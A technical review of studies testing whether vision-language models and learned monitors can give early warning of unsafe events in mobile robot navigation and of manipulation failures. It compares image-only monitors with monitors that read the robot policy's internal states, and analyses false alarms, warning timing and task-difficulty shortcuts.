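*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three VLMs could warn of unsafe events in time, using recordings of mobile robots driving among people and obstacles. For each judgement, the models received only images up to that moment. The study then compared the time of each warning with the start of the next unsafe event.

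The 25 recordings contain 34,912 frames. Fifteen recordings show an indoor robot moving among people, three show an indoor PAL Robotics TIAGo robot, and seven show a robot in outdoor crowds. The VLMs were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision with seven to eight billion parameters. None had been trained on the task. Each model received 2 to 32 recent frames, either alone or with the robot's own measurements of its motion and of the distance to obstacles. That made 96 combinations of model, input and number of frames.

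### What counts as unsafe, and as a useful warning

Farooq and colleagues sorted every frame into one of three states, mostly by the distance between the robot and the nearest person or obstacle.

| Recordings | Unsafe | Potentially unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRoN (indoor, among people) | Bumper contact, or a person within 0.6 m | Proximity signal, or a person at 0.6–1.2 m | Otherwise |
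| PAL Robotics (indoor) | Obstacle in front within 0.35 m | 0.35–0.80 m | 0.80 m or more |
| CrowdBot (outdoor crowds) | Person or obstacle within 0.5 m | 0.5–1.2 m | 1.2 m or more |

The VLMs had to choose among the same three states. The prompt described a potentially unsafe state as one that might soon become unsafe if the robot kept moving, and an unsafe state as contact, extreme closeness or a collision that the robot could no longer avoid. The prompt left out the distances because they would have revealed how the frames were labelled.

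An answer of "potentially unsafe" counted as a warning. To be useful, it had to leave the robot enough time to react and stop:

$$T_{\text{required}}=T_{\text{reaction}}+\frac{v}{|a|}+T_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed when it starts to brake, $a$ is its braking deceleration, and $T_{\text{margin}}$ is extra time for safety. Because a warning could also come too early, Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as actionable only if its lead time was between $T_{\text{required}}$ and $T_{\text{required}}+A$, and they tried values of $A$ from one to five seconds.

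They took the speed from the recordings but don't state the other values, so this example uses invented numbers. A robot driving at 1 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs one second to stop. With half a second to react and half a second of margin, the required lead time is two seconds. If $A$ is three seconds, a warning four seconds before the unsafe event is actionable, one eight seconds before is too early, and one a second before is too late. If the first warning comes when the robot is already within the unsafe distance, the model has missed the event.

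### Many warnings, few at the right time

None of the 96 combinations identified more than 1.06 per cent of the unsafe frames. Qwen with camera images alone was the most accurate, classifying between 71.7 and 73.4 per cent of all frames correctly, but always answering "safe" would have been correct for 71.6 per cent, because 24,996 of the 34,912 frames were safe.

Qwen did extract some information from the images. Its Macro-F1, which averages the scores for the three states equally, however rare each state is, was between 41 and 43 per cent. The program that always answers "safe" would score 28 per cent. With 32 frames, adding measurements of motion and distance raised the share of potentially unsafe frames that Qwen recognised from 31 to 50 per cent.

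Farooq and colleagues then examined whether the models warned before the 86 unsafe events in the recordings. They tested 24 combinations, chosen by how well the models classified frames with different numbers of images. These included InternVL with both kinds of input and Qwen with the added measurements, but not LLaVA-OneVision. The table shows five of the 24, with the widest window for a useful warning ($A=5$ seconds). The last column is an estimate, explained below.

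| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed | Safe frames mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 frames and measurements | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 | 16% |
| Qwen, 6 frames and measurements | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 | about 21% |
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 | about 28% |
| InternVL, 30 frames and measurements | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 | about 46% |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 | about 48% |

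InternVL warned before as many as 84 of the 86 unsafe events, but no combination gave an actionable warning for more than 19 of them (22 per cent). With the window for actionable warnings narrowed to one second, the highest number was nine. Even with the widest window, most warnings came too early.

Including more past frames didn't reliably help. InternVL gave the most actionable warnings when it had only the current frame and the one before it. Two frames show little about how a situation is developing, so the model may have been responding to how close things looked rather than working out where the robot and the people around it were heading.

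### Whether the models anticipated danger or just warned often

Farooq and colleagues argue that a VLM can still be useful even if it recognises unsafe frames poorly, because it may notice signs of growing risk beforehand. They suggest that the danger may be easier to recognise shortly before a collision than during it, when the images may be blurred or blocked.

The prompt may explain the low recognition of unsafe frames better than blur from impact does. A model that hadn't been given the distance limits could reasonably answer "potentially unsafe" when a person was half a metre away and nothing had touched the robot. The low recognition would then partly reflect a different threshold for "unsafe". Blur is unlikely to be the main reason, because 962 of the 1,419 unsafe frames came from PAL Robotics' recordings, where an obstacle within 35 centimetres made a frame unsafe even without a collision.

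The claim of useful anticipation is harder to support, because frequent warnings can precede most events by chance. Suppose a monitor ignored its images and warned on a random 28 per cent of frames. It would give at least one warning in the ten frames before an event with probability

$$1-(1-0.28)^{10}\approx 0.96$$

InternVL, given two frames, warned before 92 per cent of the events. Frequent warnings alone could produce a figure that high, though this comparison is rough because the model's answers to neighbouring frames are not independent.

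Farooq and colleagues don't report how often the models warned during safe stretches, but their other figures allow rough estimates. Qwen with 32 frames and measurements mislabelled about 16 per cent of safe frames, judging by its accuracy and the share of potentially unsafe frames it recognised. For InternVL with six frames, accuracy alone gives a range of 24 to 58 per cent. The published Macro-F1 narrows this to about 48 per cent, assuming the model seldom answered "unsafe". The other estimates in the table rest on the same assumption.

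In these five combinations, the models that mislabelled more safe frames missed fewer events, as we would expect if they differed mainly in how readily they warned. The share of mislabelled safe frames tripled, but the number of actionable warnings changed much less, rising from 14 to 19 and then falling to 17 or 18.

Some of those mislabelled frames were probably justified warnings, since a good early warning may come while the robot is still at a safe distance. But InternVL, when given two frames, mislabelled roughly 7,000 safe frames, and there were only 86 events to warn about. Qwen, when given 32 frames and measurements, could to some extent tell near from far, since it recognised half of the potentially unsafe frames and mislabelled only 16 per cent of the safe ones. This does not show that it could tell which close encounters would become unsafe, because the potentially unsafe label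 describes the present distance and most frames with that label did not lead directly to an unsafe event.

The timing rule may be too harsh on the models. It doesn't specify which warning counts when there are several, but the large number of early ones suggests it uses the first. If so, a model that began warning ten seconds before an event and continued until it happened would be marked as too early, even though a robot that slowed down in response would have been safe. The drawback of such a warning depends on how often the robot also slows down when there is no danger.

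Filtering out less confident answers wouldn't have solved this for InternVL, which was considerably more confident when it was wrong than when it was right if given 26 or more camera frames. Qwen was more confident when it was right.

There is also no comparison with a simple distance alarm. A laser scanner would reproduce the PAL recordings' labels exactly, because the labels came from laser scanner data. A VLM would have to add something the scanner doesn't provide, such as recognising that a person is about to step backwards, but labels based on distance can't show whether it does.

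### More capable models and imminent collisions

The three VLMs were small, so more capable ones might do better. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which has additional training for robotics. A simulated four-legged robot with an arm shared a home with a simulated person. The models had to determine from images of three moments whether the robot was about to hit the person, something else or nothing.

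Collisions with furniture or walls happened within about a second after the last image, and collisions with the person happened between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds after it. Even a correct answer would have come too late for the robot in the example above, which needs two seconds.

Each of the three answers was right for a third of the 450 clips, so guessing would have scored about 33 per cent. With images from the robot's arm and the person's head, the models scored between 41 and 52 per cent, depending on the model and on whether they also received depth images. On average, they recognised 57 per cent of the coming collisions with the person but only 34 per cent of those with the surroundings.

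The models raised many false alarms on near misses, clips in which the robot and the person were less than 1.5 metres apart but didn't collide. With ordinary colour images, GPT-5.5 predicted a collision in 77 per cent of these clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64 per cent and Gemini Robotics-ER in 34 per cent. Wang and colleagues treat differences below roughly 20 points as too uncertain to interpret, which includes the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

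An overhead map of the scene, showing the paths of the robot and the person, lowered these rates to 34, 28 and 6 per cent. The map shows the direction of movement, which the models apparently struggled to work out from the camera images. However, the models became worse at recognising collisions already under way, because a map of paths doesn't reliably show contact.

An expert who judged a sample of the same clips outperformed all three models. Adding two outside camera views raised the expert's Macro-F1 for early warning by 15.4 points but changed the models' scores by at most 6.4 points. With all four views, the expert raised false alarms on 22 per cent of the near misses, less than a third of the rate for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The images therefore contained evidence that these models didn't use. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and may use more of this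 evidence.

### The same pattern in video of people and traffic

Tests outside robotics report the false-alarm rates missing from the study of mobile robots. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) contains 481 videos of situations that lead to an accident, such as a child climbing out of a cot or a car braking ahead, and 259 in which nothing dangerous happens. People marked the first frame that justified a warning and the first frame of the accident. Thirteen general-purpose models received the videos in short overlapping clips and could warn at any point.

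Gemini 3.1 Pro warned at least one second before the accident in 93.6 per cent of the dangerous videos. In only 30.8 per cent did its first warning come after the first visible sign of danger and still at least one second before the accident. In 20.0 per cent it also named the right danger, a score no other model exceeded. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.2, 28.1 and 14.3 per cent on the same three measures, and gave at least one false warning in 46.7 per cent of the safe videos.

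Zhao and colleagues found that the more sensitive models missed fewer accidents, but their additional warnings mostly came before any danger was visible. For all 13 models, the share of well-timed first warnings was between 9 and 31 per cent. These results resemble those for mobile robots, and the safe videos in this study show that frequent warnings lead to false alarms.

The test also favoured the models because Zhao and colleagues kept only accidents that could be foreseen from the images and prevented. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models they used to help select these accidents. Real monitoring would also include accidents with no visible warning signs.

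Results depended heavily on the setting. In footage from homes and surveillance cameras, Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56 per cent of the dangerous videos and gave false warnings in 23 per cent of the safe ones. In driving videos, it timed its first warning correctly in only 6 per cent of the dangerous videos and gave false warnings in 82 per cent of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dangers at home tend to look unusual, whereas traffic just before a crash looks much like any other traffic. In their view, the models respond to activity in the scene without predicting whether it will lead to harm.

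### Why results from navigation don't carry over to grasping

A moving robot usually gets close to a person before hitting them, and a well-aimed camera can record the distance shrinking over several seconds. Conflicts over shared workspace also tend to develop in view. An external monitor therefore has visible evidence before the event, even if current VLMs use it poorly. Farooq and colleagues also mention a monitor by Peña-Narvaez and colleagues that estimates near-term risks and triggers a fallback action before a collision or workspace conflict, but they cite no figures for it.

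A bad grasp often gives much less warning. When the gripper is off target, its fingers may block the camera's view of the error, and a weak grip on a plate can look firm until the plate tilts. VLMs tend to miss such details even in recordings of finished attempts, so a model that notices a person approaching may still fail to predict that a robot will drop a plate.

Some manipulation failures resemble navigation failures because the robot visibly travels some distance first, as when an arm swings towards a glass or a robot carries a plate to the wrong cupboard. A VLM might predict these failures from the scene alone. However, the high false-alarm rates on near misses suggest that it would also need to know the robot's planned movement, which would often show whether an arm heading for a glass is about to stop or turn.

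### Asking before the gripper closes

*FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to grasps by adding a VLM supervisor that checks the policy's decisions to open or close the gripper. When the policy proposes such a change, the supervisor receives the current image, the task and a question such as whether the gripper should close in the next step. It answers either "yes" or "no", and a "no" comes with a correction, such as a small move to the left. In the plate example, the supervisor would receive the question just before the fingers closed, so a correct "no" would predict the bad grasp and could prevent it.

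This supervisor is not quite an external monitor, because the question it receives indicates that the policy is about to move the gripper. It has no access to the policy's internal states or to the rest of the proposed movement.

The supervisor is a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which Yang and colleagues trained mainly on examples generated from successful demonstrations. They took images from up to three steps before the gripper opened or closed and calculated how far the robot still had to move. From these examples, the model learns to judge whether the gripper is in position, without anyone having to record failures. Yang and colleagues generated 100,000 examples for each of the three types of robot, and added 10,000 annotated examples from simulation and from real robots under human control.

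Across two simulated and two real tasks, the average success rate rose from 74.4 per cent without the supervisor to 82.1 per cent with it, or three more successes in 48 simulated attempts and nine more in 100 real ones. When the supervisor could no longer suggest corrections to where the robot should move, the average was 75.4 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from those corrections.

The supervisor helped more when random disturbances pushed the robot's hand off course, with an average success rate of 66.1 per cent compared with 50.8 per cent without it. Yang and colleagues report that the disturbances lowered success by 31.3 per cent without the supervisor and 16 per cent with it, but both figures are percentage-point drops from the full system's undisturbed average of 82.1 per cent. The 31.3-point drop therefore includes the effect of removing the supervisor. The robot without the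 supervisor lost 23.6 points from its own undisturbed average of 74.4 per cent.

These gains are the best evidence here that a VLM can help before a manipulation error happens, but they don't show how often the supervisor rejected a good grasp or how many of the failures it caught. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor can't respond when an object slips after the grasp, because it runs only when the gripper is about to open or close. They suggest adding force sensors, since contact forces don't show up in images.

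*WAtcher* (2026) gave VLMs and similar models more information about the robot's next move. Each of its 300 questions included the current camera views, the robot's state and the proposed action chunk, which covered about one second of movement. The models had to predict whether executing the chunk would cause a hazard during that second, or a fall within half a second of the robot letting go of an object. In 100 of the questions the chunk caused one of these outcomes, and in the other 200 it was safe.

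None of ten models without special training exceeded 73.0 per cent balanced accuracy. With more detailed inputs and one example of each type of hazard, the best model reached 81.0 per cent. A detector trained for the task averaged 94.2 per cent.

The general-purpose models handled hazards that were explicit in the commands, but they mostly missed collisions when the commands specified target positions for the joints of two arms. To predict those collisions, a model has to use the joint positions to work out where each arm will go. In questions about a knife near a hand, the models responded to the knife's presence rather than the hand's position. At least eight of the ten models missed the same 26 hazards, and the trained detector caught 22 of them.

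## Whether a monitor needs access to the policy

The models in WAtcher received the robot's proposed action chunk, which an external monitor never has. Römer and colleagues consider such information essential for early prediction, and Park and colleagues conclude that a policy's internal states give a richer signal than images. Mahato and Ren left open whether those states contain anything a monitor couldn't get from the camera.

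### What access could add in principle

Access to the policy may matter less than it seems, according to a general argument that none of these researchers make. The argument is about what a monitor could learn from unlimited examples, so it doesn't show what works in practice.

A policy in use is fixed. At each step it receives some input $o$, made up of camera images, joint readings, the instruction and anything it remembers from earlier steps. That input determines how likely the policy is to choose each action. The chance that the rollout fails is then

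$$P(\text{fail}\mid o)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\,P(\text{fail}\mid o,a)$$

where $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$. A policy-reading monitor has information about the right-hand side. But an outside monitor that receives the same input, and has watched this policy succeed and fail many times, can learn the left-hand side directly. It doesn't need to know how the policy weighs its actions.

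For a given policy, the input also determines the two warning signs that FIPER uses, which are how unfamiliar the scene is and how widely the possible actions scatter. The policy computes its internal states from the input too, together with random noise if it generates actions from noise. So the outside monitor lacks only the particular action that the policy has drawn this time.

When a policy chooses its plan at random, a monitor that sees the chosen plan can forecast failure better than one that sees only the camera view. Suppose that, from one view of the plate, the policy plans a secure grip half the time and a grip on the rim the other half. The secure grip fails 5 per cent of the time and the rim grip 75 per cent. The outside monitor's best forecast is a 40 per cent chance of failure, while a monitor that receives the chosen plan can forecast 5 or 75 per cent. This advantage shrinks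 once the arm starts to move, because the camera then shows which way it is going. This source of advantage is absent if the policy always chooses the same action for the same input.

A zero-shot VLM has a different disadvantage, because it doesn't know the policy it is watching. Suppose two policies can control the same robot. From one particular image, policy A fails 10 per cent of the time and policy B 70 per cent. If either is equally likely to be running and the monitor isn't told which, its best forecast is

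$$0.5\times 0.10+0.5\times 0.70=0.40$$

If a monitor that doesn't know which policy is running has to answer yes or no, it should always predict success, and it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. A monitor that knows the policy would predict success for A and failure for B, and would be wrong only 20 per cent of the time. A record of each policy's past attempts would close this gap, and a few seconds of watching the robot move might too, but better vision wouldn't.

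The argument holds only if the monitor has the cameras, joint readings, instruction and memory that the policy has. If the policy has a camera on the robot's wrist and the monitor has only a view of the room, the monitor may miss a bad grip that affects the policy's actions. An outside monitor can also have more information than the policy, for example from an extra camera or a longer memory.

The harder condition is learning from a limited number of rollouts. The policy's network already extracts the features of the scene that matter for its actions, so failures could be easier to learn from its internal states than from raw images. Measuring any advantage requires comparing monitors that use internal states with monitors that use images, all trained on the same rollouts.

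### ReAP's two monitors

Liu and colleagues make such a comparison. Their system, ReAP, combines a detector that receives only camera images with a predictor that also receives the policy's proposed actions. Neither uses the policy's internal states.

The detector passes the current images through DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder with fixed weights. A trained network condenses the result into a short list of numbers, $z_t$, and converts them into a risk score between 0 and 1. The detector receives no instruction, joint readings, earlier images or clock, so it has considerably less information than a monitor could have under the argument above.

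Its training uses successful and failed rollouts from the policy, labelled only by their outcome. Every timestep of a successful rollout gets the label 0. In a failed rollout of $T$ timesteps, the label rises steadily:

$$y_t=\frac{t}{T-1}$$

This reduces the mislabelling that Park and colleagues criticised in SAFE, and nobody has to mark when each failure begins. However, it assumes that every failure develops at the same steady rate.

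The predictor estimates what the detector will make of the scene after the next $H$ actions. It takes the current image features and the proposed actions, and calculates a change to $z_t$:

$$\hat z_{t+H}=z_t+\Delta(\text{image features},\,a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})$$

The detector's final stage then converts $\hat z_{t+H}$ into a risk score, as it would for a real image. During training, the predictor learns to match the $z$ of the later image and to give the right risk. It predicts one step ahead for OpenVLA and ten for the other policies. ReAP raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold, which comes from successful rollouts.

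Liu and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO-10, with 300 training and 150 test rollouts for each policy. They also tested π0.5 and Fast-WAM, a policy that includes a video model, on eight tasks each from the simulated benchmark RoboTwin, with 192 training and 96 test rollouts. The monitors with access to the policy included SAFE, FIPER, and RND applied to the policy's internal states. Each cell gives TWA, then balanced accuracy, averaged over five threshold settings.

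| Policy | Detector (images only) | Predictor (images and actions) | Both combined | Policy-reading monitor with the best TWA | Policy-reading monitor with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.671 / 0.744 | 0.683 / 0.764 | 0.701 / 0.770 | SAFE-MLP: 0.622 / 0.687 | FIPER: 0.559 / 0.808 |
| π0 | 0.750 / 0.838 | 0.755 / 0.831 | 0.780 / 0.865 | SAFE-MLP: 0.758 / 0.869 | RND: 0.751 / 0.874 |
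| π0.5 | 0.689 / 0.795 | 0.695 / 0.792 | 0.701 / 0.785 | RND: 0.667 / 0.733 | FIPER: 0.645 / 0.815 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.626 / 0.752 | 0.640 / 0.761 | 0.651 / 0.779 | SAFE-LSTM: 0.578 / 0.636 | SAFE-LSTM: 0.578 / 0.636 |

The image-only detector beats every monitor with access to the policy in three of the four settings on TWA, Liu and colleagues' main measure, and comes close in the fourth. But it trails the best of those monitors in three settings on balanced accuracy. Access to the policy gives no consistent advantage on either measure.

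The monitors were also more or less cautious, which affects both measures. Because Liu and colleagues count a missed failure as a detection time (DT) of 1, the published averages determine each monitor's true negative rate:

$$\text{TNR}=2\,\text{TWA}-1+\text{DT}$$

On OpenVLA, the detector caught 70 per cent of failures and flagged 21 per cent of successes, while SAFE-MLP caught 49 per cent and flagged 12 per cent. On π0, the detector raised fewer alarms than SAFE-MLP, catching 71 per cent of failures and flagging 3 per cent of successes, compared with 84 and 11 per cent.

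### How much depends on training and thresholds

Which monitor is more accurate can depend on the training labels. Liu and colleagues trained SAFE on the same rising labels as their own detector. When they instead labelled every timestep of a failed OpenVLA rollout as a failure, the balanced accuracy of SAFE-MLP, which uses the policy's internal states, rose from 0.687 to 0.797, while their own detector's fell from 0.744 to 0.669. However, both monitors raised their alarms much later with these labels, and their TWA fell to 0.50 or below.

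Thresholds matter as much. A threshold that varies over time has to follow either the number of timesteps so far or an estimate of task progress. On OpenVLA, switching the detector's threshold band from estimated progress to timesteps lowered its TWA from 0.671 to 0.535, a drop nearly three times the detector's lead over SAFE-MLP. For most monitors, Liu and colleagues chose the best variant on separate validation rollouts, which is fair but requires labelled failures.

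The comparison also left out Hide-and-Seek, which outperformed SAFE-MLP in most of the tests by Park and colleagues. Hide-and-Seek's scores in those tests can't be compared with the detector's, because the two papers used different rollouts and threshold settings. SAFE-MLP had a TWA of 0.69 on π0's training tasks in one paper and 0.76 on π0 in the other.

Even so, the detector's results weaken the claim that internal states carry a richer signal. Park and colleagues based that claim on a comparison between a monitor trained on failures and a VLM without such training. Most of the difference disappeared once both kinds of monitor learned from the same rollouts. Even without the network that condenses them, averaged DINOv2 image features gave a TWA of 0.635 on OpenVLA, compared with 0.622 for SAFE-MLP.

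### Robometer, a vision-language model trained on the same rollouts

ReAP's detector is not a VLM, so its results show what information images contain, but not whether a VLM can use it. Robometer, the progress estimator that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested against STAC, fills this gap because it is built on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose VLM (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026).

The model was trained on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. An extra marker follows each video frame in the model's input, and a small network converts the model's internal state at that marker into an estimate of progress between 0 and 1. For successful recordings, the target is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed at that frame.

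That rule doesn't work for failures, whose progress nobody has labelled. Robometer therefore also learns during training to judge which of two videos better carries out the instruction. It should rank a successful attempt above a failed one, and a video of the right task above one of a different task. The developers also made artificial failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its progress.

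Robometer can detect failures without access to the policy. On seven real-robot tasks, without further training on them, its average F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.81. GPT-5 mini scored 0.33, and a baseline that used token uncertainty scored 0.48. However, F1 doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. In one published example, Robometer's estimate rises as the robot carries a marker pen towards a holder and drops sharply only when the pen falls.

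Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on their own training rollouts and ran it every four timesteps on eight frames from the attempt so far. It raised an alarm when its estimate fell below the range that successful rollouts usually reached by that time.

| Policy | Robometer, fine-tuned | ReAP's image-only detector | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.669 / 0.739 | 0.671 / 0.744 | 0.622 / 0.687 |
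| π0 | 0.714 / 0.831 | 0.750 / 0.838 | 0.758 / 0.869 |

The figures are again TWA and balanced accuracy. A VLM with no access to the policy had a higher TWA than every monitor with access on OpenVLA, and matched the TWA of LogpZO, the score from FAIL-Detect, on π0. This suggests that VLM monitors are not inherently unsuited to early prediction, at least as TWA measures it.

But Robometer is not the kind of VLM monitor that Agia and colleagues proposed, and here it had also learned from this policy's failures. Liu and colleagues found that Robometer gave high progress scores to some failed rollouts. They link this to the trouble VLMs have with small visual differences.

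### What the proposed actions contribute

By the argument above, access to the policy gives a monitor only one advantage, which is knowing the action the policy has chosen. One test of ReAP's predictor seems to show that this helps a lot. When Liu and colleagues replaced all the actions with zeros and retrained the predictor for OpenVLA, its TWA fell from 0.683 to 0.520.

This overstates how much the actions help. The image-only detector scores 0.671 without receiving any actions. The predictor adds a change to the detector's own $z_t$, so a predictor that learned to add nothing would score about the same. The version without actions did much worse, which suggests a problem with how it learned and not just missing information.

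In a second test, Liu and colleagues kept the trained predictor and gave it actions from another rollout of the same task. Its TWA fell to 0.618, though the error in the predicted $z$ rose by only about 7 per cent. The test shows that the predictor uses the actions it receives and that wrong ones mislead it, but not how well a monitor could do without actions.

Comparing the predictor with the detector gives a fairer estimate. The predictor's lead in TWA is 0.012 on OpenVLA, 0.005 on π0, 0.006 on π0.5 and 0.014 on Fast-WAM. Each lead is smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of the two scores across three training runs.

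OpenVLA always produced the same action for the same input in these rollouts, so its figure doesn't measure the value of knowing which action the policy sampled. Any real gain must come from other information in the action. The action may reflect the instruction, which the detector never received, or how the policy interpreted the scene.

Predicting further ahead didn't help either. When Liu and colleagues varied the horizon on π0 from one to 30 steps, TWA stayed between 0.736 and 0.755, and the average detection time between 0.461 and 0.479. The two longest horizons gave the latest alarms. Ten steps are less than 2 per cent of a failed LIBERO-10 rollout, which lasts 535 frames. If the predictor helped mainly by showing the future, longer horizons should have brought earlier alarms, unless the predictions became too inaccurate to use.

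The best evidence that actions help is that combining the predictor with the detector raised TWA by 0.012 to 0.030 over the detector alone. In one OpenVLA test with 75 failures, the predictor caught 17 that the detector missed, and the detector caught four that the predictor missed. On π0, with 60 failures, the detector caught nine that the predictor missed, and the predictor caught four that the detector missed.

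Some of these catches are consistent with a danger visible only in the plan. In one OpenVLA rollout, the gripper turned too far during a grasp, and only the predictor raised an alarm. But when either of two imperfect monitors can raise an alarm, the pair will catch more failures than one alone and also raise more false alarms. On OpenVLA, the combination flagged 27 per cent of successful rollouts, compared with 21 per cent for the detector alone. Combining two image-only detectors from separate training runs would show how much of the gain comes from the actions, but Liu and colleagues don't report that test.

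### Whether the alarms came before the error

On average, ReAP's alarms came before the point that Qwen3.5-9B marked as the onset of failure. Liu and colleagues published this comparison only for the two parts combined. The false alarm rates below follow from their other figures.

| Policy | Failures caught | Average lead | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 61 of 75 | 8.1% of the rollout, about 43 timesteps | 27% |
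| π0 | 47 of 60 | 4.5% of the rollout, about 24 timesteps | 5% |

The π0 result is more impressive because frequent alarms can't explain it. STAC and Diff-DAgger had longer lead times on π0, but both flagged more than three quarters of the successful rollouts.

Access to the policy did not ensure an early alarm. On OpenVLA, four of the five policy-reading monitors raised their alarms, on average, after the failure had begun, and the fifth, SAFE-LSTM, caught only 12 of the 75 failures. FIPER was late by 49 per cent of the rollout. It is poorly suited to OpenVLA, which has no natural spread of actions, so Liu and colleagues had to create one artificially. But FIPER was also late on π0, by 18 per cent of the rollout.

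It is less certain whether the image-only detector alone would have been in time. For the failures it caught, its published alarm times average about 21 per cent of the way through the rollout on OpenVLA and 25 per cent on π0. The combined monitor's figures imply average onsets at about 25 and 27 per cent. The detector's alarms therefore came around the onset, perhaps slightly before it, although the two averages cover different sets of failures. The alarms of the predictor, which knows the actions, averaged 21 and 22 per cent, so knowing the actions made alarms only slightly earlier on π0 and no earlier on OpenVLA.

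The onset labels are uncertain, since GPT-5.2 marked much later onsets in the recordings from Park and colleagues. If onsets in Liu and colleagues' rollouts were that late, ReAP's lead would be several times longer than reported, and it would be harder to explain what the monitor had detected so long before anything went wrong.

### Hard tasks and elapsed time

One possible explanation is that the monitor recognised which task the robot was attempting. In the simulated tests, a single monitor covered all the tasks, and the robot failed at some tasks much more often than others, so recognising the task would help predict failure. In plots by Liu and colleagues, general image features grouped mainly by task, so the first image alone is probably enough to identify the task.

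Their success rates for π0.5 allow a check. The policy succeeded in only 20 to 37.5 per cent of its attempts at four of the eight RoboTwin tasks, such as putting bread in a skillet, and in 62.5 to 72.5 per cent at the other four. Suppose a monitor raised an alarm at the first timestep of every attempt at the four hard tasks and never otherwise. With equal numbers of attempts, it would catch 70 per cent of the failures and flag 28 per cent of the successes. Since its alarms come at time zero, its TWA would be

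$$\tfrac12\,(0.70+0.72)=0.71$$

That score is higher than any monitor in the comparison achieved on π0.5, including ReAP (0.701), even though this imaginary monitor ignores everything the robot does. But it uses the true success rates, which a real monitor would have to estimate from 24 training rollouts per task.

The same rule, applied to Fast-WAM's three hardest tasks, would give a TWA of 0.59, which is above the best policy-reading monitor but below ReAP's detector at 0.626. ReAP's balanced accuracy on π0.5, 0.785, also exceeds the imaginary monitor's 0.71. ReAP therefore learned more than which tasks are hard, but TWA doesn't measure how much of its early warning came from knowing task difficulty. Policy-reading monitors trained on several tasks could also rely on task difficulty.

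A warning that the robot is about to attempt a task it usually fails can be useful. But an operator could get the same information from a list of success rates, and it doesn't help them decide which attempts at that task to stop.

A detector can also use elapsed time as a shortcut. ReAP's detector does not receive elapsed time as an input, but its training labels rise with time in failed rollouts, so it may learn to recognise scenes typical of the late stages of a failure, such as an arm still hovering over an unfinished task. The threshold also depends on time. Once a rollout has lasted longer than the average success, the threshold stays at the level suited to a nearly finished task, which makes an unfinished task easier to flag.

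Robometer is partly protected against this because Liang and colleagues trained it on clips with a fixed number of frames, so it couldn't use a recording's length to judge the recording's quality. Liu and colleagues reintroduced time by comparing Robometer's estimate with the progress expected by each timestep. This is reasonable for a monitor meant to detect that a robot is behind schedule, but such a monitor can't detect a delay until it has begun.

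Elapsed time alone can't explain ReAP's results, however. When ReAP caught a failure, its alarm came on average 17 per cent of the way through the rollout on OpenVLA and 22 per cent on π0. A monitor that used only elapsed time would raise many false alarms if it triggered that early, unless most successful attempts at these long tasks had already finished.

The real-robot tests remove the task shortcut because each of the three tasks had its own monitor. With 40 test rollouts per task, the combined monitor's TWA was 0.603 for folding cloth, compared with 0.624 for the best policy-reading monitor. The scores were 0.818 and 0.801 for stacking plates, and 0.718 and 0.668 for picking up cubes. The results are close again on the first two tasks, but they don't show how the image-only detector would have done by itself.

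### Learning from failures and moving to other tasks

Like the model that Sudhakar and colleagues trained, these monitors need examples of failures from the policy they watch. At the policies' overall failure rates, 300 training rollouts would include about 140 failures for OpenVLA and 60 for π0. ReAP's training used only 40 rollouts for picking up cubes with a real robot, but the operator would have to collect new rollouts for each task.

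Some of the failures might come from other tasks. In a simulated experiment, Liang and colleagues trained Robometer first on 1,709 successful demonstrations and then with 1,929 failed attempts added, and tested it on tasks outside the training set. Adding the failures raised the average difference between its final scores for successes and failures from 0.22 to 0.46. Failures at other tasks in the same simulator therefore helped Robometer rank finished attempts, but this difference does not measure how soon it warns of a failure.

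ReAP transferred poorly to new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained it on seven LIBERO-10 tasks with OpenVLA and tested it on the other three, using thresholds set on successes from those three. Its TWA was 0.568, compared with 0.701 when trained on all ten. The policy-reading monitors scored between 0.523 and 0.556, and the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between training runs. We would expect such a drop on new tasks if the monitors had partly learned which tasks were hard, although new objects and movements would also make the problem harder.

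Access to a policy's internal states may give a monitor an advantage on unfamiliar tasks. In Park and colleagues' tests, Hide-and-Seek kept a TWA of 0.66 on OpenVLA's unseen tasks, compared with 0.59 for SAFE-MLP. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ReAP led SAFE-MLP by a smaller margin, 0.568 to 0.537. The two papers used different rollouts and threshold settings, so only a direct comparison could confirm the advantage.

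### Moving a monitor from one policy to another

Unlike an outside monitor, a monitor that reads a policy's internal states generally can't be used with a new policy unchanged, because each network has its own states. SAFE, for example, takes 4,096 numbers as input from OpenVLA and 1,024 from π0, and the numbers have different meanings in each.

Liu and colleagues trained monitors and set their thresholds on one policy's LIBERO-10 rollouts, then tested them on the other's. The table gives TWA.

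| Monitor | Tested on π0: trained on π0 / on OpenVLA | Tested on OpenVLA: trained on OpenVLA / on π0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAP, both parts | 0.780 / 0.746 | 0.701 / 0.629 |
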